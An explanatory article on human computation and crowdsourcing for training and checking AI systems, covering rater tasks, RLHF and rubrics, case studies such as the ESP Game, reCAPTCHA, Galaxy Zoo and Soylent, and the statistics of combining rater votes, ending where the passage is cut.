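# Human-in-the-loop task design and incentives for people who check or train AI systems

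## What human computation is, and what people do for AI systems

Human computation is a way of solving problems in which a computer system runs a process and assigns some of its steps to people. People do the steps that software does badly or cannot do, such as reading a smudged word in a scanned book, saying whether a photograph shows a tree, or deciding which of two chatbot answers is more useful. AI companies buy a great deal of this work to train and evaluate their systems. A rater is a person who labels data, writes or compares AI answers, or checks AI output. How good a rater's work is depends partly on the rater and partly on how the organiser sets the task, controls the quality of the answers and pays for them.

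### Human computation and crowdsourcing

The modern use of the term "human computation" goes back to computer scientist Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis, which was about using human processing power on problems that computers cannot yet solve. In their 2011 survey, *Human Computation*, Quinn and Bederson compared that definition with later ones and identified two conditions. The problem has to fit the general form of a computation, so that a machine might someday solve it, and the computing system or process has to direct what the people do.

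In Quinn and Bederson's view, Wikipedia does not meet the requirement of direction, because its contributors choose which articles to write, and a computer free to choose its own tasks would no longer be a computer. PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, does not meet it either, because people made those links for their own reasons, in some cases before the method existed.

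Crowdsourcing overlaps with human computation but is not the same. The journalist Jeff Howe coined the word in 2006 for taking a job that an employee would normally do and offering it to a large, undefined group through an open call. Crowdsourcing replaces the usual workers with members of the public, while human computation replaces a machine with people. Translation can be both, since machines and professionals already do it. Organisciak and Twidale concluded in *Design Facets of Crowdsourcing* (2015) that neither idea contains the other, because crowds can collaborate in ways that are not computation, and human computation does not need a crowd. For example, a company that contracts forty lawyers to grade a chatbot's answers is doing human computation without an open call.

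The requirement that the problem be a computation is hard to apply to some of the work AI companies now buy. Quinn and Bederson doubted that PicBreeder, a site where users evolve pictures by picking the ones they like, counted as computation, because the choices are subjective. Judging which of two chatbot answers is better is also partly a matter of taste. Quinn and Bederson also quote a looser definition, a computational process with humans in certain steps, which covers such judgements. It fits this work because the system picks the question, displays the two answers and records the choice.

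The phrase "might someday" also means that the boundary of human computation moves. Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025), in *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, reviewed the 250 articles that the field's main conference published between 2013 and 2024. Early articles dealt with labelling, quality and incentives. From 2018 the topics shifted towards explaining AI systems and making decisions with them, and by 2023 the word pair "crowd" and "worker" had disappeared from titles and abstracts. Generative AI can now do many of the tasks that organisers used to send to crowds.

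### Six dimensions of a labelling task

Suppose a photo archive wants its users to be able to search for trees. It has 10,000 photographs, and it pays people a few cents each time they say whether one contains a tree. Quinn and Bederson classify human computation systems along six dimensions, all of which apply to this job. They use "requester" to mean the end user who benefits, here the person searching the archive.

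| Dimension | What varies | In the tree task | A different choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why people take part | A few cents per photograph | Enjoyment, altruism or public recognition |
| Quality control | How the organiser guards against bad answers | Three people label each photograph, and some photographs have known answers | A second group of workers reviews the work of the first |
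| Aggregation | How separate answers become one result | Majority vote | Each worker improves on the previous worker's version |
| Human skill | What ability the task draws on | Visual recognition | Understanding language |
| Process order | Who acts when: worker, requester, computer | Workers label, a user types a query, the computer finds matches | The computer tries first and passes on what it cannot read |
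| Task-request cardinality | How many workers serve how many requests | Many workers serve any number of searches | A few workers answer one blind user's question about one photograph |

Quinn and Bederson advise being very specific about the skill people contribute. The archive can have people label its 10,000 photographs once and leave the searching to the computer, which is far cheaper than paying a crowd to look through all of them for every search.

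Two of the quality controls in the tree task, redundancy and gold questions, are used in almost every system of this kind. Redundancy means giving the same item to several raters and combining their answers. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. The archive pays three times as much for that gain. The gain also depends on the errors being independent. A banana plant looks like a tree but botanically is not one, so all three raters may make the same mistake, which makes the majority answer wrong too.

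A gold question is an item whose correct answer the organiser already knows, mixed in with the others to check the raters. Somebody who clicks at random has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more out of ten yes-or-no gold questions right. Somebody who always clicks "no" will do much better if most of the correct answers are "no", so the set needs both answers. Catching a few people this way can help a lot. In Quinn and Bederson's experience with Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online jobs, a small number of workers produced a large share of the bad work. Oppenlaender and colleagues cite user studies from 2008 in which almost half of the responses from Mechanical Turk were uninformative, and later work showing that workers can game gold questions. The method also needs items with a known right answer, which are hard to find when the task is to say which of two essays is more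 persuasive.

### Five classes of system

Most systems belong to one of five classes, which differ mainly in why people take part.

- Games get players to produce useful data while they try to score points, as in the ESP Game, where two strangers have to agree on a label for an image.
- By-product systems attach the work to something people are doing anyway: reCAPTCHA got web users to transcribe scanned words while they proved to a website that they were human.
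- Volunteer science projects such as Galaxy Zoo, where amateur astronomers annotate images of galaxies, rely on interest in the subject.
- Paid microtask markets offer small jobs, often for a few cents each, to anyone who meets the requester's criteria.
- Expert contracting firms recruit professionals, usually by the hour, to write and grade material for AI companies.

AI companies have largely moved from microtask markets to contracted experts. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, and at one time it served more than 500,000 workers. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), Amazon closed it to new customers from 30 July 2026, and AI laboratories now tend to use specialised vendors with vetted experts. PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026) quotes a notice from a month later that the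 whole service would close on 30 September. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026) reports that Mercor, one of the newer firms, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that a dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour there. By contrast, about 90% of tasks on Mechanical Turk around 2010 paid ten cents or less.

Academic researchers kept using crowds for longer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds, 47 of them using Mechanical Turk. The most common purpose was to evaluate the output of AI models (58 researchers), followed by annotating text for qualitative analysis (45), training models (38) and validating data (36).

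### The jobs people do for AI

Labelling is the oldest of these jobs. A rater assigns a category to an image, a sentence or a web page, and a model learns from the labelled examples. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, suggests that generating data this way is the most common use of crowds in machine learning.

Raters also write example answers for training models. After its first round of training, on web text, a language model continues a question instead of answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Training on questions paired with good answers corrects this. People used to write the answers, but stronger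 AI models now write better ones at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

In a comparison task, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. This is much easier than writing a good response. The preferred response may still be wrong, because the rater only has to judge it better than the other one.

Writing grading criteria is a newer job. Software can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work contains, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). The article describes a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on one such project. They wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed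 checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

A checklist of this sort is called a rubric, and it can serve directly as a training signal. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for an answer as w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each s is the answer's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. For a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric might give a weight of 5 to listing exactly five, 3 to drawing each from a different culture, and 1 to clear writing. A clear answer with five artefacts, two of them Egyptian, then earns 6 points out of 9. Another AI model usually scores the answers, so the human work is in writing the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on rubrics clearly beat training on overall ratings.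 AI models can also draft rubrics, but it is an open question whether theirs are as good as an expert's in fields like law.

Checking output means deciding whether something an AI has produced is right. People did this job before chatbots existed. In a game called FACTory, for example, players confirmed or corrected common-sense facts that the Cyc system had inferred from text. Unlike a labeller, a checker sees the machine's answer before giving their own. An organiser can test checkers with seeded errors, which are gold questions where the AI output is deliberately wrong. Some papers call these "sentinel tasks".

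### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons highly valuable. A model that has already learned from examples to answer questions produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters say which they prefer. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that preferred ones tend to score higher. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))), where s is the score. Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives a probability of about 73%. Finally, the original model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this last stage. The reward model replaces them and scores far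 more answers than they saw, so a preference they share, such as for long answers, can carry over to the finished model. Because the score only approximates what people want, engineers also limit how far the model can move from its starting point.

AI models can make the comparisons too. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons have little noise but more bias. People do still have some bias, such as the liking for long answers. Redundancy averages out noise but not a bias that every judge shares, which may be part of why the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Some researchers send difficult items to people and the rest to an AI.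 This is a form of routing, which means giving each item to whichever of the two should judge it better.

### What a designer can change

According to Vaughan, labels go wrong either because workers are imperfect or because they have too little reason to try. A system's designer can respond by changing the task, the quality control or the incentive.

Changing the format of a task can greatly change how much information similarly qualified people provide. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model complete 30 realistic legal assignments at three levels of quality, set by varying its instructions. Practising lawyers from a single pool then judged the answers in two ways, by scoring them against an expert's rubric and by picking the better of two. The comparisons recovered the intended order far more faithfully, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150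 for the rubric scores (1 would be a perfect match), and took less than half the time. The gap was narrower for individual judgements, at 0.669 against 0.542. The researchers built in the order that counted as correct, and better rubrics might have done better. A rubric also has uses that a set of comparisons lacks, because other people can inspect it and apply it again.

Quality control requires extra raters for redundancy and trusted answers for gold questions. The effects of incentives are harder to predict. Quinn and Bederson point out that money makes people easy to recruit but also gives them a reason to cheat, especially when they are anonymous. Performance-based pay is meant to remove that reason by tying pay to the measured quality of the work, so it depends on quality control. It also needs an effort-responsive task, one on which trying harder produces better work, so a bonus will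 not help a rater who cannot tell a good contract from a bad one.

No single kind of evidence can settle which of these changes work. For example, a company that introduces a bonus for accurate checking and sees fewer errors has often changed its instructions and staff too, so its record shows that the whole arrangement can work, but not how much the bonus contributed. A theorist can prove that the bonus makes careful checking the most profitable choice if raters respond to money as the model assumes. An experimenter who gives the bonus to a random half of the raters can isolate its effect, though usually over a short session and on items with known answers. An audit of the finished dataset shows how many errors got through, but seldom why. The raters know whether the time limit made careful checking impossible, but those who talk to reporters or fill in surveys are not a random sample of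 the workforce.

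## What deployed systems achieved: games, volunteers and paid crowds

Human computation systems often depend on strangers whom the organiser cannot supervise. Four systems that researchers launched between 2003 and 2010 show how to get useful work from such people. They relied on different motives, but each built a quality check into the task. Machines can now do most of what people did in these systems, and the people who still take part have different jobs.

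| System | What people do | Why they take part | What checks their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP Game | Guess what word a partner is typing for the same image | Fun and points | The partner, a stranger, has to type the same word |
| reCAPTCHA | Type two words from scanned pages | Access to a website | The system already knows one of the words |
| Galaxy Zoo | Sort galaxies by shape | Interest in astronomy | An entry test, then dozens of votes on each galaxy |
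| Soylent | Proofread or shorten a text | A few cents per task | Other workers vote on each edit |

### The ESP Game

In 2003, search engines identified pictures mainly from the text around them, often incorrectly. Google's first image result for "car" was a map of Chicago. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish (2004) proposed having people label images by playing a game.

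The server pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. They cannot communicate or see each other's guesses. Each types words until both have typed the same one, which becomes a label for the image. The match earns them points and brings up the next image, and they try to get through 15 images in two and a half minutes. The image is the only thing they have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match, even though the rules don't require it.

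Once a pair agrees on a label for an image, the game makes it a taboo word for later pairs. Neither player can type the word, its singular or plural, or a phrase that contains it. Without this rule, most pairs would settle on something obvious such as "man", and later pairs would add nothing new. If earlier pairs have agreed on "purse", "bag" and "brown", the next pair has to find something more specific. The game displays up to six taboo words per image. When pair after pair gives up on an image, the system retires it for several months.

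Taboo words do not fully solve the problem, because players rewarded for agreement still choose the most obvious word left. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that a language model can often predict that word from the existing labels.

Players could also cheat by agreeing on a website to type "a" for every image. To make this harder, the server starts games only every 30 seconds, which mixes up people who log in together, and it does not pair two players with the same internet address. A sudden drop in the time pairs take to agree suggests collusion. The organisers can then match players with recordings of earlier games, so that typing "a" no longer works.

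In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP Game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Over 80% of them played on more than one day, and 33 people played more than 1,000 games each. A pair of players produced about 3.9 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could have put one label on each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 images, each with its first six labels, to 15 people who had not played the game. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and thought that only 0.1 had nothing to do with it. Another 15 people described 20 images in their own words, and for every image the three most common words were already among the game's labels. The images in both tests came from the first 1,023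 to collect more than five labels, which left out any image on which players had trouble agreeing.

Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran it as Image Labeler until September 2011, according to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013). Von Ahn and Dabbish had a goal they considered more important than the labels themselves, which was to help researchers build software that could label images. Such software now exists, so there is little need for players to label pictures of everyday objects. Techlusive's *No more CAPTCHA?* (2026) reports Google's view that AI models can solve the website puzzles that require visitors to pick out buses or traffic lights.

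### reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, for instance by asking visitors to type distorted letters. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008) estimated in *reCAPTCHA* that people typed more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day. Their system used that effort to transcribe old books and newspapers. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, failed on about 20% of the words in older prints with faded ink.

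Two OCR programs read each page. If they disagree about a word, or the word is not in the dictionary, the system marks it as suspicious. It then shows the word to a website visitor next to a control word, which serves as a gold question. If the visitor types the control word correctly, the system lets them in and records their other answer as a vote. The two words appear in random order, both distorted, and OCR has failed on the control word too. The visitor can't easily tell which word is the test, so they have reason to try hard on both.

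Each person's answer counts as one vote and each OCR program's guess as half a vote. A spelling needs 2.5 votes to win. Suppose the word is "morning", and one program reads it correctly while the other reads "moming". Two visitors who type "morning" bring it to 2.5 votes, and the system accepts it. If both programs were wrong, it takes three visitors. When the first three visitors agree with each other but with neither program, the system also uses the word as a control word for other people. If visitors disagree, the system shows the word to more of them, and if six ask for a different pair before any spelling wins, it discards the word as unreadable. About 68% of words needed only two people.

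To measure reCAPTCHA's accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles published between 1860 and 1970. reCAPTCHA got 216 of the 24,080 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. One of the OCR programs on its own got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professional transcript originally contained 189 errors, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's. This is the best accuracy test of the four because it used a random sample and compared reCAPTCHA with both software and professionals. Its one weakness is that the researchers checked the transcript for errors only where a system's answer differed from it, so they would have missed any mistake that the professionals and reCAPTCHA shared.

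In its first year the system collected 440 million correctly transcribed words, the equivalent of about 17,600 books. Visitors spent no extra time on it, averaging 13.1 seconds compared with 13.5 for an ordinary CAPTCHA. Website owners had their own reason to adopt it, since programs that could solve some other CAPTCHAs more than 90% of the time failed on all of its challenges. The programs failed because the challenges used words that software had already been unable to read.

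The arrangement therefore worked only as long as machines were bad at the task. In April 2026 Google, which now runs reCAPTCHA, introduced a check in which a visitor scans a QR code with a phone and transcribes nothing. Techlusive describes this as a change from proving that you are human to proving that your device is trusted. The QR code appears only when traffic looks suspicious, and ITC.ua's *QR-код вместо "Я не робот"* ("A QR code instead of 'I'm not a robot'") reports that reCAPTCHA remains the basic layer of the new product. CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA* ("Google's new CAPTCHAs are designed to resist AI") notes the irony that people's CAPTCHA answers had long helped train AI.

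AI models still fail at some CAPTCHAs. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a powerful Claude model that had to find the odd shape out and kept rechecking the same images until the puzzle expired.

### Galaxy Zoo

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly 900,000 galaxies, far too many for astronomers to sort by eye. Many researchers used colour as a substitute for shape, because spiral galaxies tend to be bluer than elliptical ones. But colour also depends on how a galaxy has formed its stars, so sorting by colour can distort studies of star formation.

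*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) asked the public to classify galaxies. Volunteers read a short tutorial and then had to classify at least 12 of 15 test galaxies correctly, a bar the team deliberately kept low to attract as many people as possible. They then classified each galaxy by choosing one of six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, and star or don't know. About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, an average of 38 per galaxy. Volunteers were unpaid and so had little to gain by cheating, and the team threw out the votes of just 36 users, who had classified the same galaxies over and over.

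The researchers also tried giving more weight to better volunteers. They started everyone with a weight of 1, raised the weights of people who tended to agree with the others, recalculated each galaxy's result, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. This gave more galaxies a clear classification, but hardly any changed class. The method favours the majority, and Lintott and colleagues warn that people can agree on a wrong answer.

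Their main catalogue contains only "clean" galaxies, those on which at least 80% of the weighted votes agreed. The volunteers matched professional astronomers' classifications of these galaxies more than 90% of the time in most comparisons. They agreed with one astronomer's catalogue 99.6% of the time on which way the arms of spiral galaxies turn, and the astronomer's catalogue was wrong in all ten cases of disagreement.

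These figures leave out the difficult galaxies, though. Just over 300,000 galaxies, about a third of the total, were clean, as were 19,649 of the 48,023 in one professional catalogue. Even among those 19,649, professionals had rejected about 13% of the galaxies that volunteers called elliptical. Lintott and colleagues think most of the rejected galaxies had a visible disc, which makes astronomers reluctant to call a galaxy elliptical. The instructions to volunteers had never mentioned discs, so more votes would not have helped.

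More votes do not remove shared biases either. When the team showed volunteers altered versions of the images, it found a significant bias towards answering "anticlockwise". Black-and-white images got more votes for "elliptical" than mirrored colour ones, 56% against 55%, so colour influenced people a little. Volunteers also became more careful during this test, so the team could not fairly compare the results with earlier votes.

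Software now does most of the classifying, and the volunteers train it. For *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 9,976 volunteers about images from the Euclid space telescope. They used these to adapt Zoobot, a model already trained on about 100 million volunteer answers, and Zoobot then produced a catalogue of some 378,000 galaxies by itself. Euclid should eventually provide about 100 million galaxies with visible detail, whereas all Galaxy Zoo projects over the previous 15 years covered at most two million.

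Walmsley and colleagues therefore collected five votes for most galaxies, where earlier projects had typically collected 40. They expected a model to learn more from rough labels on many galaxies than from precise labels on a few, although they did not test this. They also left out featureless galaxies, partly because a long run of them might put volunteers off.

The accuracy test used 3,500 randomly chosen galaxies, each labeled by 25 volunteers. When more than 80% of the volunteers agreed on an answer, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on all 13 questions, and over 99% of the time on seven of them. It did less well on galaxies that divided the volunteers, partly because 25 votes can't measure a nearly even split precisely. Because the test treats the volunteers' answers as correct, a model that had learned their biases would still score well.

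In other projects, volunteers work on what a machine has already sorted or labelled. According to ESA's *Euclid Space Warps* (2026), AI ranked 72 million galaxies by how likely they were to be gravitational lenses, which bend the light of objects behind them. Volunteers inspect roughly the top 300,000, so they won't see any lens that the AI ranked lower. NASA's *Be a Clump Scout and Help Reveal Secrets of Stellar Nurseries* describes a project in which a model draws squares around possible clusters of new stars, and volunteers check its work by moving, deleting or adding squares.

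Some volunteers have mixed feelings about the use of machine learning in their projects. Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025) reports that about a third of the projects on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo, now use it, and that participants' reactions have varied. After a year of discussions with volunteers and experts, Burgess and Blickhan (2026), in *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*, announced the platform's first set of principles for using AI.

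### Soylent and Find-Fix-Verify

Soylent connected Microsoft Word to a paid crowd. When a user selected a passage and pressed a button, the software posted small jobs on Mechanical Turk for people to proofread or shorten it. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), who built Soylent, had run dozens of experiments on the platform, and their rule of thumb was that about 30% of the work on open-ended tasks like these is poor.

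"Soylent: A Word Processor with a Crowd Inside" describes two kinds of worker who cause trouble. A "Lazy Turker" does as little as possible to get paid. One, asked to proofread a school essay full of mistakes, corrected a single character. An "Eager Beaver" does too much. One, asked to reword a phrase, replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row, which left the sentence ungrammatical.

Bernstein and colleagues' solution, Find-Fix-Verify, splits the job into three steps.

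1. **Find.** About ten workers each mark passages that need attention. The software keeps a passage if at least 20% of them marked it.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite one of these passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only that passage.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote one can vote.

If the same person found and fixed the errors, a lazy worker would fix only the easiest one. Separating the steps gives that worker a passage that other people have picked. An eager worker can't damage text outside the passage, and the voters can reject a string of synonyms. Separate steps also let the software identify which edits try to fix the same problem, so it can offer the user a choice between them.

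The researchers tried the proofreader on five short texts that contained 49 errors. The workers caught 33 errors and corrected 29 of them, while Word's checker found 15. Workers earned six cents for a Find task, eight for a Fix and four for a Verify, and proofreading a paragraph cost $3.40 on average. The user typically waited about 18 minutes for workers to accept the tasks, and the work itself then took less than three minutes.

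All four errors that workers caught but did not correct were in passages with a more obvious mistake. The workers fixed the obvious one and stopped, so the split had not eliminated laziness within a passage. Voters also made mistakes in a separate test on shortening text. Of the 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters removed only 19 of these, and they also rejected 15 rewrites that were fine.

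This was a prototype, and its builders chose the texts. They compared it with Word's checker but not with an equal number of workers who each edited the whole paragraph, so some of the benefit may have come from paying more people rather than from separating the steps.

Generative AI has taken over many tasks from crowds, including Soylent's. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph gets a rewrite within seconds and only has to decide whether to accept it. That decision corresponds to Soylent's Verify step, in which voters let through about half of the ungrammatical rewrites.

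### Why the designs worked, and for which tasks

In all four systems, quality control is part of the work. When two ESP players agree on a word, they produce a label and check it at the same time. *Considering human aspects on strategies for designing and managing distributed human computation* (Ponciano, Brasileiro and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between preventing faults and tolerating them. Galaxy Zoo does both, using an entry test to prevent faults and 38 votes per galaxy to tolerate them.

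The ESP Game and reCAPTCHA go further and make honest work the easiest way to succeed. A player who ignores the image will rarely match a stranger, and a visitor who types nonsense probably won't get into the website. Soylent does this less well. A careless edit could earn a worker the same few cents as a good one, so the design mostly limits the harm that careless workers can do.

The builders did not run their systems with and without each feature, so nobody knows, for example, how many different labels the ESP Game would have collected without taboo words. Researchers could compare ways of counting votes afterward, as Lintott and colleagues did with their weights, because this needs only existing data.

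The participants also chose to take part. People who found the ESP Game dull could stop playing, and a small group of enthusiasts does most of the work in Galaxy Zoo projects. Their results may not apply to a contractor who must review a fixed quota of AI answers. Paid workers may well behave differently from volunteers even on the same task. Researchers later tested this with Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project that searches for planets around other stars.

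Above all, these are tasks where an ordinary person can recognise a good answer. Most people can see that a picture shows a purse or that a scanned word says "morning". Soylent's workers had trouble when a text required specialist knowledge. They did not know that "GUI" stands for graphical user interface, so they could not tell that the writer had meant the plural. The same problem is much more serious when people check AI output in fields like law. Two people with no legal training might agree that a contract drafted by a chatbot looks fine, and both miss an unenforceable clause.

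## Statistical theory: combining several unreliable answers

Galaxy Zoo, reCAPTCHA and Soylent all settled questions by vote. If voters make mistakes independently, the gain in accuracy from voting is easy to calculate. Real groups usually gain less, mainly because people tend to get the same items wrong.

### Majority vote

The earlier calculation for three people labelling photographs of trees works at any level of accuracy. If each rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. When p is 0.75, each term is about 0.422, so the majority is right 84% of the time.

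A majority of five is right if three, four or five of the raters are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 0.75, this is 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237, or about 90%. For any odd number of raters n, the formula adds up C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k larger than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
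|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

The Marquis de Condorcet studied majority voting in 1785. If raters are right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If they are right less than half the time, adding raters lowers the majority's accuracy toward zero. Even when adding raters helps, the gains shrink quickly. If each rater is right 75% of the time, going from one rater to three raises the majority's accuracy by nine points, while going from five to nine raises it by less than six.

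### Giving better raters more weight

Majority vote treats all raters alike, which wastes information when some are much better than others. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the organiser would do better to follow the best rater alone.

The best rule weights each rater by the log-odds of being right, w = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's probability of being right. A strong rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and two weak raters who are each right 60% of the time get ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, apiece. If the strong rater says "yes" and both weak raters say "no", "yes" wins by 2.20 to 0.82.

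The weights come from comparing how likely those three answers are if the truth is "yes" and if it is "no". If the truth is "yes", the strong rater is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is "no", the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the answers make "yes" four times as likely as "no". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 is the natural logarithm of four, allowing for rounding.

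When votes are weighted by accuracy, six raters who are each right 60% of the time can outvote one who is right 90% of the time if all six agree. They seldom do, so it takes a majority vote of about 40 such raters to match the stronger rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the opposite one.

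In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no rule makes fewer errors than a majority vote with weights based on each rater's accuracy. The proof assumes that the organiser knows everyone's accuracy, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and that errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as truly restrictive. When all raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal, so plain majority vote is optimal. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves the same for questions with more than two options.

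In practice the organiser has to estimate accuracy, for example from gold questions. Somebody who gets ten out of ten right has infinite estimated log-odds and would overrule everybody else. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record, which turns ten out of ten into eleven out of twelve and gives a weight of 2.40. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can't exceed 0.5, so it makes less use of a single outstanding expert.

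### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the true labels and each rater's error rates together when neither is known. An organiser who knew the true labels could count each rater's mistakes, and one who knew the error rates could work out the most likely labels. Dawid and Skene were interested in errors in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

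One model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each response for each true answer. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure. For example, a rater who calls every large plant a tree does very well on photographs that contain trees and poorly on the rest, so their "no tree" answers are more reliable than their "tree" answers.

The method starts with a rough guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the confusion matrices from the current labels, and the second uses those matrices to recalculate the probability of each label. Here is one round for three raters and six photographs.

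| Photograph | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority | Probability of a tree after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tree | tree | no tree | tree | 75% |
| 2 | tree | no tree | tree | tree | 75% |
| 3 | no tree | no tree | tree | no tree | 0% |
| 4 | no tree | tree | no tree | no tree | 0% |
| 5 | tree | tree | tree | tree | 92% |
| 6 | tree | no tree | no tree | no tree | 43% |

To estimate how accurate each rater is, we treat the majority answer as the truth for now, so photographs 1, 2 and 5 count as containing trees. A said "tree" for all three, while B and C each said it for two. On photographs 3, 4 and 6, each rater correctly said "no tree" for two of the three.

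**Estimate the labels.** On photograph 6, A said "tree" and the others said "no tree". If there is a tree, the probability of these answers is 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If there isn't, it is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27. Half of the photographs currently count as showing a tree, so the two possibilities are equally likely before considering the answers, and the probability of a tree is (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/27) = 3/7, or 43%.

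The next round re-estimates the matrices, counting photograph 6 as 0.43 of a tree. The photograph's probability of being a tree then rises to 56%, which overturns the majority. A had agreed with the majority on five photographs and the others on only four each, so the method now gives A's answers more weight. From then on, its answers match A's on every photograph.

Six photographs are too few to justify that much trust. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes the main weakness of the Dawid-Skene model as unreliable estimates when each rater has given few answers. The matrix also grows with the square of the number of options, so sorting dogs into 120 breeds requires 14,400 entries per rater. Simpler versions use a single accuracy figure for each rater, or pool raters who make similar mistakes. An organiser can also include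 gold questions to anchor the estimates.

Recommendations differ on when to use methods more complex than a majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines the labels of eleven AI models by plain majority, arguing that complicated methods can fit noise when there are 10 to 20 fairly good raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene or a similar model when agreement between raters is low or they seem to have systematic biases. These recommendations are compatible, since weighting raters helps little when they are all about equally good.

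An organiser may also want to know how certain each label is, for example to decide which photographs need another rater. The majority's share of the votes is a poor measure of this. If five independent raters are each right 75% of the time and split four to one, the majority has 80% of the votes but a 96% chance of being right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with actual accuracy on 39 sets of human labels. On average, vote shares were too low and the Dawid-Skene probabilities too high. The Dawid-Skene model treats every vote as independent evidence, which probably explains at least part of its overconfidence.

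### How many non-experts equal one expert?

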